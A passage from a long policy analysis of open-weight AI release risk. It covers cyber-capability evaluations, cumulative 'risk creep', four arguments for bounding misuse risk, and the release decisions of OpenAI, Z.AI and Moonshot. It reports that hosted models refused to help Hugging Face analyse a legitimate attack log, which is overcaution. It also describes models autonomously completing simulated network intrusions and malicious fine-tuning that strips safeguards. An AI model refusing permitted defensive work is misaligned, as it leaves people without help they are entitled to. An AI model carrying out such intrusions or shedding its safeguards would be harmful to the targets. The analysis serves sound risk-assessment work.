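| Flaws that the model used to run its own code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Steps completed in the network attack, average | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 was well behind the US models on both tests. But it completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, which only hosted models had done in the institutes' earlier tests. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way into the network. The simulated network had no active defenders, and its designers had deliberately left a route through it.

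The institutes tested the US models with the providers' outer safeguards switched off, so for an attacker who can't get past those safeguards, the more relevant comparison is between Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Roughly six weeks after GLM-5.2 came out, Kimi K3 scored about a third higher on ExploitBench and got six steps further in the network attack. A developer that compared Kimi K3 only with the best hosted models would miss that increase.

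Newer results are mixed. *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, from the-geek.ru, describes a test by the company Vals on simulated corporate networks. A DeepSeek open-weight model completed 73% of the tasks, compared with 81% for Daybreak, an OpenAI model available only to trusted partners. An attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol, another OpenAI model.

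Hosted models have since advanced again. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a much better protected simulated network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. If open-weight models stay no more than seven months behind, one of them should be able to do this by mid-2027. But AISI had cautioned in July that the gap it had measured didn't predict whether open-weight models would match the sudden improvements that began with Mythos Preview.

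### Why the measurements disagree

Some tests have become too easy to show a gap between models. On one set of high-school mathematics problems that CAISI used, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% and Mythos Preview scored 95.0%. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. An overall measure of the gap therefore depends on how many tests of each kind it includes.

Longer tasks also require more than hacking skill. When a model gets stuck partway through a simulated attack, AISI can't always tell whether the model lacks the skill for the next step or has lost track of its plan. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them.

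A model may score misleadingly well on public tests if its training data included the questions. Z.AI placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language.

Developers may also have trained some models on the answers of a hosted one, a method known as distillation. US officials have accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on output from Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder suggests that this could explain why Kimi K3 does better on general tests than on hacking, since Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests and the training data would contain few answers to them. The explanation is plausible, but the test results don't establish that distillation took place. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) disputes the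 claim that distilled models are always inferior, citing GLM 5.1's hacking ability as a counterexample.

Most of these tests probably overstate the gap because evaluators put little effort into eliciting open-weight models' full capabilities. AISI didn't tune its set-up for the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. CAISI left GLM-5.2's refusal training in place. Small changes can matter, since GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.AI supplied.

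A better set-up might improve hosted models too, so it wouldn't necessarily shrink the gap. Retraining could shrink it, because attackers can retrain only the models whose weights they have. In the hacking study by Wei and colleagues, $36 of computing raised an open-weight agent's score by more than 40%. A developer should therefore treat a measured gap of six months as closer to the longest likely head start than to the shortest, at least for hacking. AISI warns against applying its figures to other abilities, so they are weak evidence about the gap in biology.

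### Small increases add up

Even if every developer measures its own added risk correctly, the total risk can rise a lot. Suppose ten open-weight releases each raise attackers' chance of success by 10%. Together they multiply it by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. In the worked example, with ten attempts a year and an initial 1% chance of success, expected successes would rise from 0.1 to 0.26 a year. No single release would add more than 0.024, so a developer that approved any release adding less than 0.03 would approve all ten.

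Ten releases needn't take long. Z.AI and Moonshot alone announced three leading open-weight models between June and August 2026: GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* judged the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss to be small, but cautioned that a series of open-weight releases could gradually reach OpenAI's "High" or "Critical" capability levels without any obvious jump. It recommended considering absolute risk as well. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, calls this pattern "risk creep" in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that nobody may notice total risk rising if the baseline rises too.

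Judging each release by its marginal risk can also make it seem that no one is responsible. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who works at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could truthfully claim that the worker would have become ill without working at that mine, but some courts would hold all five owners liable.

One remedy is to measure every release against a fixed date. The tenth developer would then report that attackers' chance of success had risen by 160% since before the first of the ten releases, not by 10%. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers at least state whether their baseline includes existing AI models, and prepare to reduce the total increase before it becomes unacceptable. Tse and colleagues propose periodic reviews of whether the accumulated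 increase should change the threshold for release.

Another remedy is an absolute limit on the total. With a limit of 0.2 successful attacks a year, the first seven releases in the example would pass and the eighth would not. This would stop the gradual rise, but the eighth developer would have to hold back a model that adds little to the total, and every developer would have a reason to publish early. Someone would also have to estimate the total, which is usually harder than comparing two models.

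### What one developer's restraint achieves

The usual objection to both remedies is that one developer can't control the total. If it withholds its model and its rivals publish theirs, attackers lose very little. The Frontier Model Forum makes the related objection that fixed baselines could hold back careful developers while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. In a safety policy that Williams and colleagues quote, Google DeepMind similarly says that some protections work only if all relevant companies adopt them.

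A developer may argue that releasing its model adds little risk because a similar one is already available or soon will be. This argument is fairly convincing when a rival has already published an equivalent, because nobody can take that model back. It is weaker when the rival's model is only expected. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies count their competitors' future models in the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. A developer might then publish to beat a rival that would have waited.

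The head-start calculation is a fairer measure of what withholding weights would achieve. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by July 27, 2026. In mid-August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.AI would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, which put their release about a month after Kimi K3's. By October, Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for hacking. So if Moonshot had offered Kimi K3 only as a hosted model and Z.AI hadn't changed its plans, attackers would have waited about a month longer for an open-weight model at least as good at hacking. That is a small benefit for a company to give up a major release for, though a month could be long enough for software makers to fix flaws they had already found with hosted models.

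## Can the risk be bounded without knowing anyone's intent?

A developer may be able to decide whether to publish a model without an accurate estimate of its risk, by showing that the risk can't exceed some limit whatever the users intend. Similarly, an engineer doesn't need to know the weight of every lorry that will cross a bridge if the bridge can hold the heaviest ones bumper to bumper. The limit can be far above the true risk, as long as it is below the level the developer would accept.

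People have offered four arguments for an upper limit on the risk that doesn't depend on knowing users' intent. They are based on what attackers can do, on assuming the worst of every user, on how many people could plausibly try, and on the absence of a catastrophe so far.

### If nobody could do it

The inability argument runs as follows:

1. Causing a particular harm takes certain abilities, materials and steps.
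2. No plausible user could manage all of them, even with the best modified version of the model.
3. People who can't cause a harm won't cause it, however much they want to.
4. So the release adds nothing to that harm, and the developer needn't ask what anyone intends.

This sets s′, the chance of success with the model, to zero in the formula for added risk, so the number of people who try makes no difference.

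The second premise has to be that people can't succeed with the model, not just that the model doesn't help them. If a model leaves each person's chance of success at 1% but leads twice as many people to try, it provides no uplift, yet the expected number of successes doubles.

Developers use inability arguments in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes an "inability safety case". Evaluators choose stand-in tasks that they believe closely track the abilities needed for severe harm, and treat poor performance as evidence that the model lacks those abilities. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the sample claim that a system can't cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". An open-weight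 developer needs to support that clause, but the paper offers refusal training as an example of this type of argument, and refusals don't survive modification. Testing only the unmodified model can't support the clause either, as the UK AI Security Institute points out.

The main objection is that tests are better at revealing danger than at establishing safety. On February 2, 2026, David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe" (House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, *Evidence*, 2026). Krueger was talking about superintelligent AI, and Zhang later applied the remark to tests of open-weight models.

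Anthropic ran into a version of this problem the same month with Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model. The model's *System Card* (2026) distinguishes "rule-out" tests from "rule-in" tests. A model that does badly on a rule-out test probably lacks the dangerous ability, while doing well means only that the test can't rule the ability out. Rule-in tests are harder, and a model has to do consistently well on them to count as probably dangerous.

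Anthropic wanted to rule out that Opus 4.6 could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. The model scored too high on most of the automated tests for them to rule this out, so Anthropic relied mainly on expert reviewers and uplift trials. In one trial, 20 molecular biologists with doctorates had up to 20 hours to design new biological workflows. Those with the model scored about twice as high as those with only the internet, but the graders didn't broadly agree that any plan was highly creative or likely to work.

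Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but warned that clearly ruling out that a model had reached it might soon be "difficult or impossible" with its current methods. It also acknowledged that it had a limited understanding of the attackers and of how a model's abilities translate into real risk, partly because it couldn't access some of the relevant information.

Some of the difficulty comes from vague thresholds. Anterola and colleagues report that when Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it found even its lower biological threshold, which concerns help for people with basic technical training, too loosely defined to judge with confidence. Clearer wording would fix that, but it wouldn't help when a test has become too easy for the model.

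If a developer hosts its model and can no longer argue that the model is unable to help with misuse, it can still argue that its safeguards keep the risk down. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* makes this argument. It assumes tests have already confirmed that the model gives meaningful help without safeguards, then estimates how much the safeguards lower the risk. This argument is much weaker for open-weight models.

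Still, Krueger's remark is too strong if we apply it to every model. If a harm requires a difficult skill and the model fails at much easier versions of it, despite the evaluators' best efforts, that is good evidence of inability. We don't need a mathematical proof to conclude that a model that can't write a working ten-line program won't run a network intrusion. But inability is easiest to establish for models that few people were worried about.

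A more ambitious version relies on obstacles that a model can't remove, such as the lack of a laboratory. If an attack requires every one of its stages, it can't be more likely to succeed than its least likely stage. A novice with at most a 0.1% chance of producing a pathogen has at most a 0.1% chance of completing the attack, even with perfect help on everything else.Anterola and colleagues identify a mistake that can make this ceiling too low. Some stages can be completed in more than one way, and an attacker needs only one of them to work. If there are three independent routes with chances r₁, r₂ and r₃, and the attacker can try them all, then:

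Chance of completing the stage = 1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × (1 − r₃)

If each of the three routes has a 1% chance, the total is about 3%. An evaluator who considered only one route would set the ceiling at about a third of what it should be, and one who missed an easy route could be much further off.

### If everyone were hostile

The worst-case argument starts from the opposite end:

1. Some users may be hostile, and the developer can't tell which.
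2. No group of users could do more harm than one made up entirely of hostile people with the best version of the model.
3. If the harm would be tolerable even then, it will be tolerable whoever the users are.

Tests such as OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss put a rough ceiling on the harm from a single misuse attempt, but not on expected harm, which also depends on how many people try.

To put a ceiling on expected harm, the developer would have to assume an attempt rate of 100%. In the earlier example, a million people downloaded a model that gave attackers a 3% chance of success. If all of them attacked, 30,000 would succeed, compared with the 0.3 successes a year that the example predicted. The ceiling is valid, but it is 100,000 times higher than the estimate, and using it to decide which models to release would rule out almost every capable model.

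A standard that assumed every user meant harm would rule out many ordinary tools. Almost anyone with a car could kill several pedestrians, but governments allow cars because hardly any drivers want to. They allow kitchen knives, petrol and computers for the same reason. Anyone who accepts these tools already relies on a judgement about what most people intend, so it would be odd to forbid that judgement only for AI models.

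The argument becomes more reasonable if the developer assumes that at least one user is hostile, rather than all of them. If one user in 100,000 attempts misuse each year, the chance that none of a million users does so in a given year is about one in 22,000. Even at a tenth of that rate, somebody would try in about 63% of years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly notes that many users won't have the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, but that highly motivated malicious actors are a concern.

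The developer has to ask how much harm one determined attacker could do. An attacker with a car might kill dozens of people before the police arrive, whereas a pathogen that spreads from person to person could kill millions. It makes sense to plan for the worst user when one success would be a disaster, and to consider how common malicious users are when each success does limited damage. Neither approach accounts for the model's benefits, which the developer would have to weigh separately.

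### Putting a ceiling on attempts

The population argument needs no information about any particular person:

1. The expected number of successes is the number of attempts multiplied by the average chance of success.
2. No more than a certain number of people will try in a year.
3. No attempt has more than a certain chance of success, even with the model.
4. So the expected number of successes can't exceed the two ceilings multiplied together.

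Insurers similarly price fire cover without knowing whose house will burn down. The argument also avoids the dispute over baselines, because an upper bound on the total risk is also an upper bound on the risk the release adds.

Suppose again that there are a million users, and that the developer is confident no attempt has more than a 5% chance of success. If at most one user in 100,000 tries each year, there will be at most ten attempts and at most 0.5 expected successes a year. The table varies the ceiling on attempts by a factor of 100.

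| Highest attempt rate per year | Attempts | Expected successes | Chance of at least one success in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1 | 0.05 | 5% |
| One in 100,000 | 10 | 0.5 | 40% |
| One in 10,000 | 100 | 5 | More than 99% |

The same model could cause one disaster every 20 years or one every ten weeks, depending on how often people attempt one. Better capability tests wouldn't tell the developer which figure is right, because the model is the same in both cases. Even a large error in the estimated chance of success would matter less than an error in the attempt rate. A probability can't exceed 100%, so the 5% ceiling can be too low by a factor of 20 at most, while the attempt rate could be wrong by a factor of thousands.

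A developer can sometimes bound the risk without knowing how often people attempt misuse. It can start with the highest number of successes it would accept and calculate how common attempts would have to be to reach it. This responds to the strongest objection to the population argument, which is that the evidence on attempts is so poor that any ceiling on them looks like a guess. With a million users, a limit of 0.1 successes a year and a 5% chance of success, two attempts a year would reach the limit, or one per 500,000 users. Few people could confidently say that the true rate is lower than that. If the highest chance of success were 0.01%, it would take 1,000 attempts a year, or one per 1,000 users. For biological attacks, almost everyone would agree that the true rate is lower, so the developer wouldn't need to know exactly what it is.

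The developer has to set the success ceiling high enough to cover the most capable attackers, or calculate a separate ceiling for each class of attacker. The earlier comparison gave a novice a 0.17% chance of completing a biological attack with the model's help, and a funded team a 15% chance. Nine novices and one such team would produce about 0.17 expected successes. Applying the novice's chance to all ten would give 0.017, about a tenth of the correct figure. Applying the team's chance to all ten would give 1.5, which is a safe upper bound but about nine times too high.

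The number of attackers may not limit the number of cyberattacks. Anterola and colleagues suggest that if AI agents run attacks autonomously at machine speed, attack volume may depend more on the AI's capability than on how many people want to use it. AISI estimated that one attempt at its simulated network attack with DeepSeek's V4-Pro costs $1.19, so $10,000 would buy about 8,400 attempts. For cybercrime, a developer would do better to base its ceiling on the attackers' money and the number of vulnerable targets than on the number of attackers.

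A conclusion about risk can hold even when one of the inputs is very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues estimate $67.9 billion a year in added cybercrime losses, assuming worldwide losses of about $500 billion, but the worldwide figure could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. With their other assumptions unchanged, the added harm would range from about $14 billion to $136 billion, far above their $1 billion benchmark. They also found that excluding phishing and other common crimes would leave over $18 billion. These results still depend on the paper's other assumptions, which are illustrative. For biology, they don't assign even illustrative values to the number of attempts or the harm from a success.

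### When an average hides the main risk

An upper limit on the expected number of successful attacks gives an upper limit on expected harm only if the developer also knows how much harm a successful attack could cause. Basing that figure on a typical attack can be badly misleading.

In the row with 0.5 expected successes a year, 99% of successes might kill 1,000 people each, and the other 1% might each start a pandemic that kills ten million. The ordinary attacks would then cause 495 expected deaths a year, and the pandemics 50,000. So 1% of successful attacks would account for 99% of the expected deaths. A developer that assumed an average of 1,000 deaths per success would underestimate the harm about a hundredfold.

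The developer wouldn't quickly discover the mistake through observation, because such a pandemic would happen once every 200 years on average, and any given decade would have a 95% chance of none. In a decade without one, the developer's estimate would look about right.

No actual year would match the average of roughly 50,500 deaths. Most years would bring no attack, some would bring one that killed 1,000 people, and very occasionally one would bring one of the worst disasters in history. A government might reasonably give such a disaster more weight than the average does, because a society can recover more easily from many small losses than from one enormous one. The government would learn more from separate estimates of the chance of exceeding 1,000, 100,000 and ten million deaths than from the average.

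For cybercrime, the average is misleading in the other direction. Most of the losses in Anterola and colleagues' calculation come from crimes such as phishing, each of which costs relatively little. The $1 billion benchmark, taken from California's advanced AI law SB 53, refers to the damage from a single incident. As the researchers acknowledge, an annual total of $67.9 billion doesn't mean that any one attack would cause $1 billion in damage. A government can therefore learn little from a ceiling on total losses about the chance that one attack will shut down a power grid.

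### What a clean record can prove

The last argument appeals to experience. People have been able to download capable models for years, and none of those models is known to have enabled a catastrophe. Stated carefully, the track-record argument is:

1. People have made n attempts, and none has succeeded.
2. The attempts were independent, and each had the same chance of success.
3. If that chance were high, at least one attempt would probably have succeeded by now.
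4. So the chance of success is probably low, and future attempts will be no different.

Statistics can make "low" precise. If each attempt has a chance r of succeeding, the chance that all n fail is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest value of r that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When r is small, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so r is approximately 3 ÷ n. This approximation of the 95% upper limit is known as the rule of three.

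After 1,000 failures and no successes, the upper limit on the chance that an attempt succeeds is about 0.3%. The true chance could be zero, but it could also be 0.3%, in which case another 1,000 attempts would produce three successes on average. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million failures without a success.

The rule also quantifies Krueger's complaint about tests. Anterola and colleagues list success rates below 5% for three models that never completed a simulated 32-step network attack. Two failed all ten of their runs, and the third failed all 15. The exact calculation gives upper limits of 26% after ten failures and 18% after 15, so the test results alone don't support the 5% figure. An evaluator would need 59 straight failures to bring the limit below 5%. A single success would have shown that a model could complete the attack.

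The rule works in a test because the evaluator counts every run and sees every result, but nobody counts the attempts made with open weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that people download gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If 1,000 of its users had attempted a serious attack and all had failed, that would be reassuring. If only ten had tried and failed, the upper limit on the chance of success would still be 26%, and if nobody had tried, the lack of successful attacks would not be evidence about that chance at all.

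Some successes also go undetected. A company may never notice that someone has copied its data, or may notice without learning that the thief used an AI model. If investigators detect only a share d of successes, the limit becomes 3 ÷ (n × d). With 1,000 attempts and a 10% detection rate, detecting no successes is consistent with a success rate of up to 3%, ten times the original limit. If n and d are both unknown, the formula gives no limit.

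The attempts aren't independent or identical either. Attackers learn from one another's failures, so the thousandth attempt may have a much better chance than the first. Models also improve, so a clean record with 2024 models is weak evidence about 2026 models.

Defenders of the argument can partly answer this by counting years instead of attempts for harms so large that everyone would notice them. If such events happen at a steady average rate and none has occurred in T years, the 95% upper limit on the rate is 3 ÷ T a year. But two years without a disaster would leave a limit of 1.5 disasters a year, and it would take 300 years without one to lower the limit to one a century. The count also has to start again when a much more capable model is released, and an attack that takes a year to prepare can't show up in the first few months after a release.

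*Beyond the Binary* (2026), an article on open-weight policy, warns against mistaking the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse for evidence of safety. The absence is some evidence, because it makes very frequent catastrophes unlikely, but it is too weak to support releasing a more capable model.

### Is safety a property of a model at all?

These arguments are all attempts to limit the estimated consequences of releasing a particular model. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that the model is the right place to look for such a limit. Their March 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology, *AI safety is not a model property*, argues that whether a request is harmful depends on context that the model usually doesn't have.

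A phishing email may tell the recipient about an urgent deadline and ask them to click on a link, as many honest emails do. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the attacker never has to show the model, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biology. Most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask concern biological engineering in general, so a model would have to refuse the whole subject to be certain of never helping one. They conclude that making a model nobody can misuse is like making a computer nobody can use for bad things. Since tests will always find that people can misuse a model, they argue that evaluators should treat the results as early warnings of what attackers will soon be able to do. They would place most defences outside the model, for instance in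 the scanners that block malicious emails.

They allow some exceptions. Sexual abuse images of children are harmful whatever the user plans to do with them, so a model can refuse to produce them without knowing the context. They originally listed sexual images made without consent as another exception, but a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person pictured agreed. They now treat that case as an example of their rule, though they still think it worthwhile for many developers to block all nude images. A developer can therefore sometimes prevent misuse within the model by blocking harmless uses too, if losing those uses does little enough harm.

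This is a strong argument against relying on refusals, and it explains why even perfect refusal training couldn't stop every harmful use. It has less force against the inability argument. A model that can't find flaws in software can't find them whatever the user's intent, because what it can do depends largely on the model itself and the tools connected to it.

A developer can't publish a model's weights for hospitals and withhold them from criminals, so it has to make one decision about the model that accounts for all the situations in which people might use it. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves count a hosted provider's ability to review an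 account's past requests as an advantage. A developer gives up more by publishing the weights when safety depends more on controls outside the model.

The essay's account of biology also needs updating. It lists growing cells in a laboratory among the hard parts of making a biological weapon, but more than half of the novices without AI in Active Site's trial did so. Making a weapon is still far harder than growing cells, but a developer should test an obstacle before using it to set an upper bound on risk.

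### Which limits hold, and for which harms

Of the four arguments, only inability makes intent irrelevant. The population argument replaces knowledge of individuals with an assumption about how many people in a large group are hostile, which is still an assumption about intent. The worst-case argument avoids that assumption only by setting a ceiling too high to use, except where even a hostile user could do little. How much any of this helps depends on the harm:

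| Harm | Most useful limit | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Any serious harm, with a weak model | Inability | The model fails by a wide margin after thorough attempts to improve it |
| A pandemic caused by a lone novice | A very low ceiling on success, multiplied by a generous ceiling on attempts | Physical obstacles remain on every route, and nobody more skilled helps |
| A biological attack by a trained team | None that is both firm and low | Very few such teams would try |
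| High-volume cybercrime | A rough ceiling on yearly losses | Money and available targets limit the number of attacks, and loss records are fairly complete |
| A major attack on a well-defended network | Inability, for models that still fall far short | Better tools and further training don't close the gap |

Physical obstacles probably limit the risk from novices more than their intentions do. With a success rate of at most 0.01%, a developer could be wrong about the attempt rate by a large factor and the total risk would still be low. The limit on major cyberattacks is less durable. Kimi K3 has already completed a simulated attack on a weakly defended network, so for the strongest open-weight models, the argument that users lack the ability now applies only to harder targets.

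Teams trained in biology are the hardest case. If such a team had a 15% chance of success and a government would accept no more than one success a century, the developer would have to be confident that no more than one team worldwide would try every 15 years, on average. Neither the historical record nor data from hosted models could justify that confidence.

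## How do developers and governments turn these estimates into release decisions?

Developers have to decide whether to publish a model even when they can't measure its risk precisely or put a firm limit on it. Many simplify the decision by setting capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they say they will add safeguards or withhold a model. Evaluators then only have to judge whether a model has reached a threshold, and the developer doesn't have to debate an acceptable number of deaths for each new model.

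Setting the threshold still requires someone to decide how much harm is acceptable. In the earlier example, ten people a year attempt serious harm, and 1% of them would succeed without the model. Suppose a developer will accept at most 0.1 added successes a year, and a hosted model's safeguards prevent three-quarters of the successes it would otherwise add. The hosted model would stay within the limit even if it could raise the success rate to 5% without safeguards. An open-weight model could raise the rate only to 2%, because attackers can remove its safeguards. If publishing the weights doubled the number of attempts, the model would reach the limit even without raising anyone's chance of success.

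Published thresholds usually describe a model's abilities in words. OpenAI's "High" level in biology, for instance, concerns help for novices. It doesn't specify how many novices would attempt misuse, so a developer that uses it to decide on a release is relying on an unstated assumption about that number.

### Lower thresholds for open weights

Concordia AI and Z.AI argue in their November 2026 framework that an open-weight model should count as crossing a threshold at a lower capability than a hosted model, but they don't quantify the difference. Tse and colleagues take their thresholds from an earlier framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab, which has "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings that call for stronger safety measures. Tse and colleagues use four dimensions to decide how much extra caution open weights need.

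The deployment environment is the setting in which people use the model, including any oversight. A hosted provider can set the same rules for everyone, but people can run open weights in a hospital, in a bank or at home with no rules. The threat source is whoever or whatever could cause the harm. A hosted provider can admit some users and exclude others, while open weights are available to everyone from casual users to teams as well equipped as the developer. Enabling capability is what the model makes possible. For open weights, Tse and colleagues measure it by what a well-resourced actor could get the model to do by fine-tuning it. Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example because DNA suppliers screen their orders.

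The deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much risk society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the first amount exceeds the second, so whether the same weights are acceptable could depend on how well prepared a society is. This is hard to apply to open weights because a release reaches every country at once. If the risk is a disease that spreads across borders, the developer would probably have to consider the least prepared countries.

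Capability tests produce scores, but the framework has no common unit for the four dimensions and no formula for combining them. Tse and colleagues recommend "a holistic judgment" instead of a separate test for each dimension. That is reasonable given the evidence, since nobody can measure most of the dimensions well. But two developers could agree on every test score and still reach opposite decisions, and a company that wants to release its model can easily persuade itself that the risk is acceptable.

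The judgement places the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | When it applies | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that others have uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned | Publishes the weights, with documentation and whatever monitoring is possible |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take measures to reduce it | Releases the model in stages, limits it to vetted users, or hosts it while evaluating a release of the weights |
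| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspends or postpones the release and evaluates the model again |

Open-weight models differ most from hosted ones in the yellow zone. A provider can keep a hosted model in this zone indefinitely by controlling its use. An open-weight developer loses that control once it publishes the weights, so a staged release makes sense only if the model will qualify for the green zone by the last stage. If the developer later reclassifies a published model as red, other people have to deal with the consequences.

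A developer could also keep some weights permanently restricted. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests that some might eventually go only to verified users for approved purposes, as some medical databases do now. This would preserve many benefits for researchers, but the restriction would fail as soon as one user leaked a copy, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model.

Tse and colleagues also base the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best hosted models. A model that exceeds them should get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only simplified tests. This spares small developers a lot of work. However, the best hosted models keep improving, so a model that needed an audit one year could qualify for simplified tests the next without being any less dangerous. Tse and colleagues partly address this by calling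 for periodic reviews of cumulative risk.

### What OpenAI, Z.AI and Moonshot decided

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 on two grounds. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) found that even a maliciously fine-tuned version of the model did worse than o3, which was itself below OpenAI's High capability threshold, and that it added little to what other open-weight models could do. Small marginal risk alone could justify one release after another, but the High threshold gave OpenAI a point at which to stop.

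Z.AI faced a harder decision with GLM-5.3, announced on August 14, 2026. It had trained the model to find software flaws, but according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model's skill at exploiting them grew more than the company had intended. In Z.AI's own tests, it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, the test of turning browser flaws into attacks, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Z.AI offered the model through its own services but held back the weights for two weeks while it worked on safeguards and had vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings.

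Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, quoted in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying the release of a model's weights. But two weeks is a short delay. A 2024 report by NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, quoted the view that substantial research during a staged release takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

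Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI, present GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release and write that Z.AI published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Z.AI had announced the length of the delay at the start and released the weights about two weeks later, as planned, so the tests seem more likely to have influenced the safeguards than to have determined whether it would publish at all. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026) reports that the licence requires some large hosting companies to pass a Z.AI security review, which could restrain a cloud company but not a criminal. Axios reported that Z.AI acknowledged it wouldn't be able to control how people modified or used the published model.

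When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it aims not to release any weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express. It had filtered hacking material out of the model's training and planned to publish the weights by November 4.

Moonshot's rule is permissive if the "absolute frontier" includes hosted models. On that reading, Z.AI could have published GLM-5.3 immediately, because its score of 54.4% on ExploitBench was well below the 78.0% that Anthropic's hosted Mythos 5 achieved. But GLM-5.3 also scored far above the 32.2% of Moonshot's own open-weight Kimi K3. If Z.AI had instead asked, as OpenAI did, how much the model added to existing open-weight models, it would have struggled to call the increase small. Like OpenAI's comparison with o3, Moonshot's rule is reassuring only if attackers can already get help from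 hosted models, but providers guard the hacking abilities of the best ones most closely.

Most developers make this kind of decision with much less testing. In a May 2026 review for RAND, Paskov and colleagues found that only one of 37 model families met all four of their proposed practices. They argue that existing evaluation practices were largely designed for hosted models and don't account for the distinct risks of open weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites their work to support its more specific claim that a worst-case assessment requires malicious fine-tuning, which developers rarely do. For most releases, then, the developer hasn't shown how capable a modified version of its model could be, which has to be established before it matters where the threshold is set.

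### Counting the help to defenders

The decisions so far mostly concern what attackers gain. Defenders can download the weights too, so a full estimate has to subtract the harm they prevent:

Net added harm = harm added by attackers − harm prevented by defenders

The second term can be large if a lot of harm is already happening. Suppose companies suffer 1,000 successful cyberattacks a year and a release would add 50 of similar severity. Defenders using the model would need to stop only about 5% of the 1,050 attacks to cancel out the increase. Biological defence has much less existing harm to reduce. In the biological example, the release raised the expected number of successful attacks from 0.1 to 0.3 a year, so defenders would have to stop two-thirds of them to break even.

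When estimating the benefits of release, a developer should count only the help that defenders couldn't have got without the weights. If a company uses an open-weight model to find a flaw that a hosted model would also have found, publishing the weights didn't prevent an attack through that flaw.

In the July 2026 letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), more than 70 companies argue that open models help defenders. They say that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, that open models let many separate teams find and fix flaws, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They acknowledge that modified versions of open models are hard to trace or reverse, but they don't estimate how many attacks open weights prevent or enable. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* (2026) counted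 77 initial signatories, and OpenAI was among those that joined later. Most of the big technology companies that signed have a business interest in open models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*.

One signatory, Hugging Face, had just experienced the benefit directly. After the July break-in by OpenAI's models, its staff used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says they first tried leading hosted models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. They then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running the model locally also meant that the stolen credentials in the log were not sent to an outside provider.

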